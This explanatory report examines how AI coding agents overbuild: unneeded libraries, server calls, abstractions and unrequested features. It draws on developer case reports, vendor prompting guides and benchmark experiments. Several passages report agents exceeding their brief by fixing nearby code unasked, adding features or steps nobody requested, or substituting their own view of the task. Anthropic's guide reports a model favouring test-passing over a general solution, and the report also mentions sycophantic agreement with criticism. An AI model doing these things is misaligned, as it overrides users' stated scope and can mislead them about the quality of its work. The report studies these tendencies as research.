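# Unnecessary libraries, server calls and abstractions in code written by AI agents

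## What counts as overbuilding, with a worked example

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it judges a task done. Many programmers who use agents for everyday work, such as fixing a bug or adding a button, complain that the agents overbuild, meaning they add code, libraries, services or structure that the task, its stated constraints and its likely near future do not need. Developers have described many incidents, and researchers have tried to measure how much of agents' code is unneeded. Both depend on what counts as needed, which is not always obvious.

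### From request to patch

A language model by itself only produces text. The program around it, the harness, gives it tools, instructions and a view of the codebase (the project's source code). *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, the name of the agent's working folder and the user's request. The model then returns either a tool call, such as a command to print a file, or a message to the user, which ends the cycle. If it returns a tool call, the harness carries out the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

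According to *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's manual for its coding agent, an agent asked to fix failing tests typically runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. The result is a patch, the set of line changes that an agent or developer submits for a task. In a shared project, the patch usually goes to the maintainers as a pull request, a proposal for them to review and merge.

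Several details of this loop can lead to overbuilding. Whatever the agent reads goes into the prompt, so patterns in the files it opens can carry over into the code it writes. The agent can run the tools that install outside code, so it can add a new library with one command. In long sessions the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed early instructions may be lost. These could include a request to add no new libraries. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary run stops when the model judges the task complete or needs more information. Passing tests can support that judgement, but tests of a search box normally check whether it finds the right records, so a needlessly elaborate search box can pass them too.

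### Dependencies, abstractions and round trips

A dependency is outside code that a project installs and relies on, including whatever that code installs in turn. Programmers also call each piece of this code a library or package. A standard library comes with the programming language, so using it requires no extra installation.

*Our Software Dependency Problem* (Cox, 2019) explains how dependencies became so small and so numerous. When programmers had to download and install each library by hand, only large ones were worth the trouble. Package managers automated this work, which made it worthwhile to publish a single short function. One package in NPM, the JavaScript registry, contained eight lines of code, and 30% of the registry's 750,000 packages depended on it directly or indirectly. Indirect dependencies are easy to overlook. In March 2016, left-pad's developer deleted it from NPM.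 It was another package with a single eight-line function, but its removal broke the builds of most users of Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside the browser, because popular projects depended on it through other packages.

An abstraction is a layer of code that hides details behind a simpler or more general interface, so that other code can use it without knowing how it works. It can be as small as one function or as large as a framework that runs a whole website. *Agentic Coding*, an essay by the web developer Wieruch, describes an abstraction as prepaid labour. Somebody has already done the work, but whoever adopts it gives up some flexibility because the original author's decisions are built into the code.

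Web applications run both in the browser on the user's device (the client) and on a server, which usually has access to the database. An endpoint is an address at which the server accepts a particular kind of request. A client-server round trip is a request from the client and the wait for the server's reply. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) put the shortest delay that people notice at about 100 milliseconds, and a round trip can easily take longer.

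### A search box for 300 invoices

This example is invented, and its figures are assumptions unless a source is cited. A page on a company's billing site loads all 300 of the company's invoices when it opens, at about 500 bytes each. A user asks a coding agent for a search box that filters the invoices by customer name.

The browser already holds every record, so the plain solution is a text field and a filter:

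```
const text = query.toLowerCase();
const visible = invoices.filter(invoice =>
  invoice.customer.toLowerCase().includes(text));
```

The page recomputes the visible list each time the text changes. React is a popular library for building web interfaces, and *You Might Not Need an Effect*, from its official documentation, recommends this approach for filtering a list before display. It says a calculation is probably fast unless it creates or loops over thousands of objects. In its sample timing, filtering an array takes 0.15 milliseconds, and it suggests optimising only at around one millisecond or more.

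Now suppose the agent first opens the neighbouring products page, which sends every search to the server because the company sells 80,000 products. The agent picks up a surface pattern, meaning a visible regularity in existing code that an agent or programmer copies without the reason behind it. It builds a working search box with a new endpoint, a function to call it, a database query, and a cache that keeps recent replies for five minutes. It also installs a search library that tolerates misspellings and brings in four more packages.

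| | Plain filter | Overbuilt search |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 1 | 7, including two that list installed packages |
| Packages installed | 0 | 5 |
| Wait after each keystroke | about 0.15 ms | about 150 ms |
| New ways to fail | wrong matching rule | wrong matching rule, lost connection, server error, late reply, outdated cache, faulty package, missing permission check |

On these figures the user waits a thousand times longer, and the delay crosses Brooks's threshold. That is the mildest of the costs.

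The overbuilt version can also show the wrong invoices. Suppose a user looking for a customer called Hartley types "har", then adds a "t" 120 milliseconds later, and the page sends a request each time. The reply for "hart" arrives first and the page shows the right list. Then the delayed reply for "har" arrives and overwrites it, so the box reads "hart" while the list includes Harris and Harper. React's documentation describes the same fault, a race condition, with the words "hell" and "hello". The fix is a few lines that mark each superseded request so that the page ignores its reply. But whoever writes the code has to know to add them, and a test that types one word and waits won't show that they are missing. Fetching also requires decisions about error messages, loading indicators and caching that the filter doesn't.

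The site is harder to maintain because it now selects invoices in two places, when the page opens and in the search endpoint. If the company later decides to hide cancelled invoices and a developer changes only the first query, the page will look correct until somebody types in the search box and the cancelled invoices reappear. With the plain filter, the developer has only one query to change, because the filter searches only the invoices that query has already returned.

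The security fault is the most serious. If the new endpoint accepts a company number and search text but checks only that the sender has logged in, not that they belong to that company, any customer of the billing site can change the number and read another company's invoices. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives nearly the same example. Its faulty program shows users a list of their own invoices but looks up any invoice number it receives, so an attacker can request any invoice. The plain filter doesn't add this risk, because it sends no request and handles only records that the server has already released to that user.

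### When the server call is right

Searching on the server would be justified if there were two million invoices instead of 300. The page would otherwise have to download about a gigabyte before anyone could search, compared with 150 kilobytes for 300 invoices. The server should hold the records, use a database index to find the matches and send back a screenful at a time. The page would also need the code that handles late replies. In React's documentation, keeping search results in sync with data from the network is a legitimate reason to fetch.

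Permissions can also make server-side filtering necessary, however small the dataset. Suppose there are still 300 invoices, but a clerk may see only those from one region. A filter in the browser would hide the other rows but leave them in the browser's memory, where the clerk could read them. The server has to select the rows, and the ownership check becomes the main reason for doing it there.

Whether a patch is overbuilt therefore depends on its requirements as well as its code. The same endpoint can be wasteful in one project and the correct design in another. Each part of a patch also needs its own justification. Having two million invoices is enough to justify the endpoint, but not the library for misspellings.

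### Four forms, and the opposite error

The invoice patch combines kinds of additions that later evidence often treats separately. The search library is a new dependency, which is the easiest form of overbuilding to count because projects list their packages in dedicated files, though the count does not show how many were needless. The endpoint adds a network boundary, splitting one computation between two machines that can lose contact or get out of sync. The cache follows from that split, since a filter that takes a fraction of a millisecond would not need one.

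An agent can add a new abstraction without adding packages or server calls. If the agent had written a general search system with interchangeable parts for invoices, products and customers, but used it only for invoices, every later reader would have had to work through the general code to find the one rule in use. The last form of overbuilding is behaviour that nobody requested. Tolerance for misspellings belongs in this category as well as under dependencies. The user wanted to narrow a list, so a search for "Harris" that also returns "Farris" and "Ferris" may be worse than a literal search.

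The opposite error is to write by hand what a good library already does. Cox warns about dependencies but gives zlib (a compression library) and PCRE (which matches text patterns) as examples of well-tested code that took real expertise to produce. An agent that wrote its own compression routine to keep the package list short would shorten it by one line but take on work that needs a specialist. Brooks made a similar argument for buying software in 1986, when he wrote that a $100,000 program cost about as much as one programmer-year, was available immediately and usually had better documentation than software written in-house.

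*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of whether coding agents add libraries they don't need or write code that a library should provide. In some tasks the project already contains a suitable library, and the agent should use it. In others the project lacks a necessary capability, and the agent should add a library. A third group tests whether the agent adds a library when the standard library or the project's own code would do, and the rest concern the choice of a safe version. One sample task asks the agent to fix how a project reads dates in a standard format. The agent passes if it calls the date library already present, and fails if it installs another or writes its own parser. Another task asks the agent to verify a cryptographic signature, and a home-made implementation counts as unsafe. Singla and colleagues concede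 that dependency choices rarely have a single correct answer, which is one reason such tests are hard to build.

How much effort a project can put in also matters. Bendersky's *Benefits of dependencies in software projects as a function of effort* (2017) proposes that dependencies help less as that effort grows, so people who favor dependencies and people who avoid them can both be right. Cox's experience with Google Code Search, begun in 2006, fits this. His team planned to use PCRE, then learned of its history of security problems and found it 70 times slower than the fastest alternative on one basic test. The team eventually wrote a replacement, which few projects could have justified.

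Coding agents change that calculation by making code written from scratch quick to produce. Wieruch built three charts for a client twice within an hour, once with a full charting library and once with low-level drawing functions. The charting library version was 80% done sooner, but the rest needed the same custom code in either version, and the library's opening animation froze. This is one developer's experience on one project, and Wieruch stresses the importance of being able to judge the output. Wieruch would still use established libraries for date arithmetic, data validation and controls that must work with screen readers. If the argument holds, it weakens the case for adding a package to save a dozen lines, but not the case for using a good cryptography library.

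### Two older ideas

Brooks divided the difficulties of software into essential ones, inherent in what the software must do, and accidental ones, which come from how it is produced. In the invoice case, deciding whether "hart" should match a middle name, or whether cancelled invoices should appear, is essential because somebody must settle it in any version. Discarding late replies is accidental because the need for it comes from the implementation. The distinction helps to identify overbuilding, but some accidental complexity is necessary. With two million invoices, handling late replies is still accidental in Brooks's sense, but the patch needs the code that does it. Overbuilding is the accidental complexity that a simpler adequate design would have avoided, plus any features that nobody needed.

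The other idea is "you aren't gonna need it", or YAGNI, a slogan from Extreme Programming, a 1990s method that favours small steps over detailed advance planning. In *The Cost YAGNI Was Never About*, Beck recalls that it came from a conversation with Chet Hendrickson, a colleague who wanted to build a complicated version at once because the simple one would not last three weeks. Beck kept repeating the phrase until Hendrickson gave in. The C2 Wiki's *You Arent Gonna Need It*, an early written statement of the rule, says to "Always implement things when you actually need them", not when you merely foresee the need.

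Martin Fowler's *Yagni* (2015) describes the harm in building something before it is needed. If the need never arises, the work is wasted. If it does arise, the team has still delayed something more urgent. The extra code also slows down every other change, and the team must repair it if they guessed the details wrong. Fowler applies this reasoning to abstractions as well as features, and considers an abstraction "presumed guilty" if it makes the code harder to understand for present purposes.

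When an agent writes the code, only the first of Fowler's costs falls much. Beck, who had a language model draft most of his piece as an explanation for other models, argues that the rule never depended on how much effort code takes to write. Adding structure early commits a project to a design before the relevant information is available, which is a loss even if writing the code takes no effort. Agents make this mistake easier to make, and developers understand the result less well because they didn't write it.

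Fowler exempts from the rule any work that makes code easier to change and any preparation that adds no complexity. Willison (2021), in *PAGNIs*, endorses exceptions for things that are much harder to add later, such as logs and a record of when each item was created. A billing system that starts recording creation times in its third year cannot easily recover them for the first two. An agent that adds that field unasked has gone beyond the literal request, but it may well have met a likely near-term need, so a definition that counted every unrequested line as waste would misjudge this case.

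## Case reports from developers and statements by the makers

Case reports are valuable mainly because the developer who set a task usually knows what it required better than anyone who reads the patch later. But they are a biased sample, since few developers write an article about an agent that added only the code it needed. The most precise report concerns a single short function.

### A branch that no input could reach

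A programmer asked a frontier model for a routine change to a project at work. The change mostly mirrored existing code, and the model wrote just over 200 lines for it. They included a 24-line function that turns any text from a user into a safe value for an HTTP header, one of the labelled fields sent with a web request or reply. The project did need such a function, because an attacker could otherwise use specially written text to insert extra headers.

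The function removed unprintable characters, replaced slashes with underscores and percent-encoded most other special characters. Percent-encoding writes each byte of a character as a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits. The function would turn "Q3/Q4 café" into "Q3_Q4%20caf%C3%A9".

The programmer confirmed that the idea was sound and that the tests covered the awkward inputs, and accepted the code. The project's coverage check, which requires tests to run every statement, then failed because no test ran the statement that adds a leading zero to a one-digit byte. A tab, for example, is byte 9 and has to appear as "%09". No input could reach that statement, because the function had already removed tabs and all other characters below the space (20 in hexadecimal), and the bytes of accented and non-Latin characters start at 80.

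Deleting the padding would have satisfied the check. But the encoding step would then have been correct only because of a filter elsewhere in the function, and a later change to that filter could have broken the encoding. The programmer instead called an existing URL-encoding function, which already handles such details. The new version was 15 lines shorter, which cut the whole change by about 8%.

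The programmer concedes that the agent's encoding was better in one way. RFC 5987, the standard it followed, allows some characters that URL encoding converts. The agent's function leaves "R&D" unchanged, while the replacement turns it into "R%26D". Both forms are legal and decode to the same text, so the simpler code just makes some headers a few characters longer.

Counting new dependencies would not have revealed this case, because the agent wrote by hand what a library function already did. The coverage check revealed it only because the agent's encoder happened to contain a branch that never ran. Coverage checks don't detect code that runs but is needlessly long, so without that branch all 24 lines would have gone into the product.

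From this experience the programmer guesses that the best models make easy tasks perhaps 10% more complicated than necessary. For this change, 8% is a minimum, since nobody tried to shorten the rest. It is a poor estimate for other changes, because the function drew attention only when a check failed on it. The comparison also favours the human, who wrote the short version after seeing the long one, with a full set of tests already in place.

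### A resilience project for a small website

In Monospace Mentor's *AI can be a great help in doing the wrong thing well* (2026), veteran operations engineer Jochen Lillich describes a day of work that the project did not need at all, unlike the header function, which did something necessary in a roundabout way.

Lillich had an agent write most of the code for Greenhouse, a side project that consists of an interactive website connected to the streaming service Twitch. Once the connection was live, the agent suggested a follow-up task to make it more resilient. The site stored a temporary identifier for its subscription to Twitch's event notifications, and the agent proposed replacing this with a permanent ownership record. It also proposed adding a "tombstone", which is a marker left in place of a deleted record, and "fencing", which stops an outdated operation from interfering with a newer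 one. Engineers use these techniques in distributed systems, where several machines must agree on shared data even when some of them fail.

Lillich did not understand the proposal but liked the idea of resilience and approved it. The first attempt took hours, and a separate agent review found that the result had too many flaws to salvage. Lillich then told the agent to split the work into smaller pieces. A few hours later it had written a lot of new code with tests, including a routine for when Twitch issues an access token but the site fails to store it. Lillich asked for a critical review of whether the everyday benefit justified the extra maintenance, and the review firmly concluded that it did not. The article does not record what, if anything, replaced the code.

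Code to recover a token that the service had failed to store might well make sense for a payment service, but it was excessive for Greenhouse, a small website that can probably ask the user to connect again. A reader who saw only the patch and its passing tests might not have noticed the excess. Splitting up a task is often good advice, but here it made things worse because it helped the agent finish a job that Lillich should have cancelled.

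Lillich also asked the agent where it had gone wrong. It replied that its own distributed-systems vocabulary had led it to add refinements far beyond what the site needed, even though it knew that Greenhouse was not safety-critical. This explanation is plausible, since an agent's earlier output stays in its prompt and can influence what it writes next. But the reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a model answers such a question by generating a likely explanation from the conversation so far and may have no access to what produced the earlier choice. Lillich's wording also implied that something had gone wrong. A researcher could test the explanation by giving agents the same task many times, half the time in technical language and half in plain words, and comparing the results.

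### Broader complaints, and the comparison with people

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a broader complaint in January 2026 after several weeks of heavy coding with Claude. In a passage quoted by a commenter on frontpage, a site that displays Hacker News discussions, he wrote that models overcomplicate code, inflate abstractions and leave dead code behind. He said they would write an inefficient, brittle 1,000-line solution, then immediately cut it to 100 lines when he asked whether a simpler approach would do. This happened despite a few simple attempts to prevent it with standing instructions. He still considered the tools a huge net improvement and found it hard to imagine going back to manual coding.

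Karpathy gives round figures for a habit of the models, so there is no specific pair of programs to compare. The cuts show overbuilding only if the 100-line versions still did everything the task required. In that case, the models could have written simple code but didn't until he asked. But he also found them a little too sycophantic, and a model that readily agrees with criticism may remove something useful along with the surplus.

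Merz (2026), in *AI usage generates a fragile codebase*, gives a smaller and more specific example from a former job at Meta. One of the best programmers on the team submitted code that used JavaScript events to change how part of a page looked when the mouse pointer passed over it. CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, has a built-in feature for this. A single rule is enough, for instance:

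```
button:hover { background: navy; }
```

The JavaScript version has to detect when the pointer arrives and leaves, and change the style each time. Merz attributes the code to heavy reliance on AI, but this is an inference, and programmers wrote hover effects in JavaScript long before coding agents existed. Merz also complains that agents often write two or three helper functions where one would do, and that they avoid repetition so strictly that the code becomes harder to understand. Merz is not a neutral source, because Merz suspects that resistance to AI tools contributed to the layoff from Meta. Merz now generates all code with AI, as the new employer expects.

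These accounts do not establish that people overbuild less than agents. In the same frontpage discussion, another developer reports that code quality has improved because agents make improvements the developer had not thought of or could not be bothered to make. Programmers who responded to the header-function account also complained of human-written examples. One had often found 20-line "minimal" examples on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, and kept the two lines that mattered. Another remembered Java examples with 500 lines of setup where five would have answered the question. A fair comparison would require an agent and a programmer to do the same task independently, and none of these developers arranged that.

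### When more handwritten code is the simpler choice

Wieruch's two sets of charts show why a patch should not be judged by its length. The client wanted a stacked bar chart, a line chart and a donut chart that matched its existing design exactly, including the spacing, entrance animations and tooltip behaviour. The project already included Recharts, a full charting library. The alternative used parts of D3, a lower-level library that converts data into positions and shapes, and drew the charts with the project's own code.

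The second set came to a few hundred lines per chart, but for this client the larger amount of handwritten code was the more direct solution. Wieruch still needed custom code with Recharts, and the only way around its frozen animation was to turn the animation off. Judged by line count alone, the second set would have looked overbuilt, because a library that seemed suitable was already there.

Wieruch distinguishes dependencies that only compute something from those that also determine parts of the design. A D3 function that converts the value 42 into a position 137 pixels across the page leaves every design decision open. A charting library also controls how the chart appears, moves and responds to the pointer. That is no drawback for an internal dashboard with standard charts, and Wieruch says it would be vanity to spend an afternoon rebuilding what the library provides in ten minutes.

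The experiment shows that the same habit, such as always using the library already installed, can produce a simple patch on one task and a convoluted one on another. Wieruch chose both designs, so the experiment is not evidence of what agents do when they choose the design themselves.

### Needless server calls

None of the accounts above describes a specific case of an agent sending work to a server when the browser could do it, so they give little support to the complaint that agents do this.

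One commenter on frontpage described something close to an unnecessary server call. The commenter asked an agent for an app that detects food, and the agent made it call Google's Gemini model over the network. The call apparently did not work, which the commenter thought might be due to a usage limit. Relying on an external service had thus given the app another way to fail. But it is hard to call the request needless, because recognising food takes a capable model, which has to run somewhere, and the commenter would have tried the same service.

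Torgunakova and Turner (2026) describe a different kind of wasted traffic in *7 signs your team is losing control of your AI-built app*. They write that a page in an AI-built app may ask the database for each item in a list separately. If a page lists 100 invoices and looks up each customer separately, it makes 101 queries where one or two would do. Nobody notices this with a handful of sample records. The extra queries run between the server and its database, not between the user's device and the server, and they come from too little design, since the remedy is a better query. Torgunakova and Turner also complain that AI features send every request straight to a model with no caching or limits, which is again a case of too little design.

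Torgunakova and Turner work for Evil Martians, a firm that sells repairs of AI-built apps, and they describe these faults in general terms. The one real case they report in detail involves no server. A designer at the firm used AI to build the first version of Harmonizer, a tool for making colour palettes. The interface became sluggish as the tool grew, and asking the agent to speed it up did not help. An engineer found that every pointer movement over the grid redrew the whole grid, and that recalculating a palette of 10 by 6 colours took 200 milliseconds. The agent's version had too little structure, so the engineer separated the calculations from the display code and moved them into a background process in the browser. The palette then ran at 60 frames per second.

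The evidence for needless server calls therefore consists of anecdotes and general descriptions. Such calls may not be rare, though, because people seldom write about a 150-millisecond delay in a search box, and a developer who never reads the agent's code may not know that the call exists.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their customers

Anthropic, which sees far more of its models' output than any one developer does, states in *Prompting best practices*, its guide to writing instructions for them, that Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 tend to overengineer. They create extra files, add unnecessary abstractions and build in flexibility that nobody requested. Opus 4.5 was the newest Opus model when Karpathy made his complaint, although he did not name the model he used.

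A company has little reason to invent faults in its own products, so this is good evidence that the tendency existed. It doesn't show how large the tendency was, because Anthropic gives no rate and no comparison with human programmers. Anthropic also advises readers to treat any technique that names a model as measured on that model, and it has since released Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5. The same guide also warns that Claude can focus so heavily on passing tests that it neglects the general solution.

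Anthropic's guides to later models mostly concern work beyond what the user requested. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* offers wording to prevent the model from tidying and restructuring code unasked at higher effort settings, which make it think more. According to *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, that model can add steps that nobody requested or apply its own judgement about what the task should be.

The most informative statement comes from Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, which reports that when a user asks for an open-ended feature, the model sometimes also fixes nearby code, extends behaviour that the task did not mention, or adds more test files than the change warrants. Anthropic reports that adding an instruction substantially reduced these extras, with no measurable change in task success. This comparison suggests that the tasks, as Anthropic scored them, did not need the extras that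 disappeared. Some may still have been useful, since fixing an old bug nearby may help the project without improving the score on the current task.

With Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, the complaint partly reverses. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* begins with a list of symptoms users may observe. One entry describes coding agents that report nearby problems without fixing them, or that repeat existing code instead of merging it. Merz complained of the opposite, agents that avoid repetition too strictly, but repeating code can also leave a project with more code than it needs. The list has no entry on unnecessary abstractions, but because it is a troubleshooting guide, this does not prove that Fable 5.2 has stopped adding them.

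Anthropic also reported in 2026 that its staff did not fully agree, but that many thought Claude's code had been worse than human-written code at the company in late 2025 and had since become roughly as good. Quality here meant whether another engineer could understand the code and build on it. This is the only one of these statements that compares agents with people, and it summarizes opinion inside the company that sells the model.

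OpenAI describes its model's restraint as a strength. *OpenAI가 공개한 GPT-6 Astra 공식 활용 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 Astra, reports the company's claim that the model keeps to the boundaries of its task and asks questions only when the answer could change the result. That may limit unrequested features, but a model can stay within its task and still complete it in a needlessly complicated way, as with the 24-line header function, which did nothing beyond what the programmer had asked for.

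## Experiments on single patches

The programmer who shortened the header function had to write a simpler version to see how much of the agent's code was unnecessary. Researchers have made similar comparisons for hundreds or thousands of tasks. Some introduce a bug themselves, so they know the smallest fix. Others compare an agent's patch with the one a project's developers wrote, or delete parts of the agent's patch and check whether the rest still works. They mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with tests that check whether a solution is correct.

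### How much larger the patches are

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted bugs in 400 Python functions averaging about ten lines. They made one or two small changes to each correct function, such as inverting a condition or shifting the end of a list slice, and kept the task only if the function then failed its tests. The smallest fix was to reverse those changes. This meant editing a single token (a name, number, operator or punctuation mark) in half of the tasks, and it never touched more than two lines.

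The researchers asked each model to repair the function and measured how much it changed. The distance d between two versions is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the number of tokens in the longer version. The excess is the part of the model's change that goes beyond the smallest fix:

```
excess = d(model's version, buggy version) − d(smallest fix, buggy version)
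```

Suppose a buggy function has 100 tokens and one of them is wrong. The smallest fix has a distance of 1/100, or 0.01. A model that makes 60 token edits and ends up with 150 tokens has a distance of 60/150, or 0.40, so its excess over the smallest fix is 0.39. The frontier models had an average excess of 0.195.

To fix a one-line error in a function, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, which validated the input, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve. The one-line fix passes the same five tests. Zhu and colleagues gave this function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, each model's median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60. Newer models did not always write smaller patches than the ones they replaced.

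Repairs to faulty list slices had the largest excess of any kind of bug, even though models fixed a high share of them (87%). Zhu and colleagues suggest that models can take a wrong index as a sign of missing safety checks, and so treat the whole function as unreliable.

They also sorted 530 repairs by five frontier models, the most heavily rewritten of those that passed the tests, into overlapping categories. About 64% added broad validation, checks or fallbacks, and 63% solved the task from scratch instead of patching the existing code. The function's outputs or side effects changed in 35%, and 24% added features such as plotting. Only 3% fell under "dependency fallback", which here means backup resources or hard-coded data, not new libraries.

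These models saw one function at a time and had no project to explore, so the results may not carry over to coding agents. The request also ended with "Fix and complete my function", and the word "complete" may have led the models to add code. Finally, not all large rewrites are unnecessary. One annotator examined 100 of the largest passing repairs and found unnecessary edits in about 82% of the clear cases, while the rest were valid alternative fixes.

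For whole projects, researchers often use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks taken from issues reported in open-source Python projects. Each task comes with the developer patch, the change that the project's own developers made. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared these with the successful patches of 28 systems from the benchmark's public ranking in November 2025. All 28 systems changed more lines on average than the developers did. The median system changed 122% more lines, edited 13% more files and added 44% more cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through the code.

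The more capable systems wrote larger patches. The 12 highest-ranked systems changed 223% more lines than developers, and the 12 lowest-ranked changed 118% more. Systems that repeatedly revised their patches changed 406% more lines than developers, compared with 96% more for those that did not. These systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not establish that revision makes patches larger.

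### Why size alone misleads

The most extreme system in Luo and colleagues' sample changed 15,143% more lines than developers. In 320 of its 341 solved tasks, the patch also edited tests or included a script to reproduce the bug. If a developer fixes a bug by changing two lines, and an agent makes the same fix but also adds a 300-line script, the agent's patch is 15,000% larger. Four systems averaged over 1,000% more changed lines than developers, and each had test edits or reproduction scripts in over three-quarters of its solved patches.

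SWE-bench Verified also stores the developers' tests separately from their fixes, so a new test makes the agent's patch larger but not the developer's, even if both wrote one.

Removing such material narrows the gap but doesn't close it. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper arguing that research on coding agents neglects the people who use them, compared the lengths of agent and developer patches after discarding test changes, newly created files and everything not written in Python. For every model examined, more than 15% of successful patches were still over one and a half times as long as the developer patch. This filtering can also hide overbuilding, because a needless layer of abstraction isn't counted if the agent puts it in a new file.

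Longer code can be the more direct solution, as it was with Wieruch's charts, so even a perfect measure of size would not identify what is unnecessary.

### Removing one block at a time

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) of Microsoft removed parts of a patch to test whether each was needed. They started from the recorded run of an agent that had solved its task and replayed its edits in sequence on a fresh copy of the project, noting which step wrote each line. They discarded about 3% of runs on SWE-bench Verified because the result did not exactly match the submitted patch.

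Next they split the patch into blocks. A block is a stretch of changed lines in one file, and two stretches form a single block if no more than one unchanged line separates them. A new file counts as one block, however long it is. The researchers then restored the old lines of one block, left the rest of the patch in place and reran the task's tests. If a test failed, they counted the block as needed. If every test still passed, they counted it as unneeded. They repeated this for each block, always starting from the full patch. The share of needed blocks is the patch's necessity precision:

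```
necessity precision = needed blocks / all blocks
```

Here is an invented example on the billing site with the search box. A user reports that the search crashes when an invoice has no customer name. The task's tests search a list that includes such an invoice. An agent submits five blocks:

| Block | Tests without it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New function that returns the customer's name, or empty text if there is none | Fail | Needed |
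| 2. Search filter calls the new function | Fail | Needed |
| 3. Spreadsheet export calls the new function too | Pass | Unneeded |
| 4. Search ignores spaces before and after the text | Pass | Unneeded |
| 5. Second check that the invoice list exists | Pass | Unneeded |

Two of the five blocks are needed, so the necessity precision is 0.4. The three unneeded blocks differ in how wasteful they are. Block 3 probably prevents a real crash that the tests don't cover, block 4 is a small feature nobody requested, and block 5 does nothing.

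Goel and colleagues applied the method to 7,660 successful runs by 18 models in GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. Of these, 6,728 came from SWE-bench Verified and 932 from DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer feature-building tasks in five programming languages. They graded the developers' patches in the same way. Their main figures cover only code blocks, because SWE-bench Verified resets the test files before grading, so removing a test that the agent wrote cannot change the result.

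### What the extra edits are

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, close to what Luo and colleagues had found. The ratio fell to 1.09 outside test files and to 0.86 for code blocks alone, so the median model changed slightly less code than the developers. Goel and colleagues defined "extra edits" as all test edits plus unneeded blocks of other kinds. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of extra edits were tests, 21% were code, 13% were documentation, and 5% were comments and formatting. On DeepSWE, 58% were code and 26% were tests.

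Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small artificial bugs in code that agents had written for 271 of the tasks. The agents' tests caught 68% of the bugs, while the projects' existing tests in the same files caught 46%. The agents' tests also caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's tests missed. A maintainer may still think a patch has too many tests, but counting every test as bloat would penalise agents for work that many projects require.

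On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch on SWE-bench Verified were unneeded. This average gives every patch the same weight, and it is lowered by the more than half of patches that have only one code block, which counts as needed by definition. Of the roughly 15,200 blocks in all the agents' patches, about 26% were unneeded, compared with 33% of the 1,317 blocks in the developers' patches. In patches with several code blocks, agents and developers both averaged about one unneeded block in four.

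Agents added most of the unneeded code as part of what they presented as the solution. They wrote 83% of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks while making the fix and 11% while revising it. Only 154 blocks came from steps in which the agent was exploring the project, reproducing the bug or testing a guess. This contradicted the researchers' prediction, made before the main experiments, that much of the unneeded code would be left over from debugging, such as print statements and temporary checks that the agent forgot to delete. A language model did most of this classification. A second model agreed with it on 84% of a sample, but no person has checked the labels.

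Models differed considerably in how much unneeded code they left. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved almost the same share of SWE-bench Verified, 80.6% and 81.4%, but Sonnet 5 left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini 3.7 Flash left 1.23. Across all 18 models, the resolve rate (the share of tasks a model solves) had almost no correlation with necessity precision (−0.10).

On DeepSWE the correlation was −0.59, so models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. The correlation was still −0.52 after the researchers adjusted for which tasks each model had solved, so it probably isn't mainly because stronger models solve harder tasks, which need longer patches. Models with similar solve rates still differed in how much unneeded code they left. Kimi K3 solved 66% of the tasks with a necessity precision of 0.82, while Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 68% with 0.73.

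### Whether agents or developers leave more

Agents left slightly less unneeded code than developers, as measured by the task tests. Their average necessity precision on SWE-bench Verified was 0.887, compared with 0.864 for developer patches. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers, and only three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left significantly more. On DeepSWE, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.797 for agents and 0.785 for developers.

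But a block can be useful even if no test covers it, like the spreadsheet fix in the example, so Goel and colleagues ran a stricter check on the blocks not yet shown to be necessary. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote short programs that called the changed code and printed the results. They ran these programs on the agent's full patch, on the patch without the block and on the developer patch. If the developer patch behaved like the full patch and not like the one without the block, they counted the block as needed.

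Suppose the developer of the billing site handled missing names in three separate blocks, one each for the search, the spreadsheet export and the monthly reminder emails. The tests cover only the search, so the developer's patch scores 0.33 and looks worse than the agent's, which scores 0.40. Under the stricter check, the developer's two untested blocks count as needed, and the score rises to 1. The agent's spreadsheet block also counts as needed, but its code for ignoring spaces and its second list check do not, so its score rises only to 0.60.

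The real results reversed in the same way. The stricter check raised the developers' average from 0.864 to 0.970 and the agents' from 0.887 to 0.925. The agents went from leading by 2.3 points to trailing by 4.5, and they trailed by 11 in patches with more than one code block. Twelve models now scored below the developers, and none scored above them.

The stricter check has its own bias, because it compares developer patches with themselves. Any developer block that changes the program's behaviour automatically matches the developer patch, so it counts as needed even if nobody requested it. The check therefore accepted 84% of the developers' untested blocks, exactly the share that changed behaviour, but only 35% of the agents'. If an agent fixes a related bug that the developer overlooked, the check does not count the fix as needed.

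Goel and colleagues also tried a rule that treats agents and developers alike and accepts any block that changes behaviour. Agents led by 0.8 points under this rule, but it accepts every unrequested feature. The data therefore do not show whether agents or developers leave more unneeded code.

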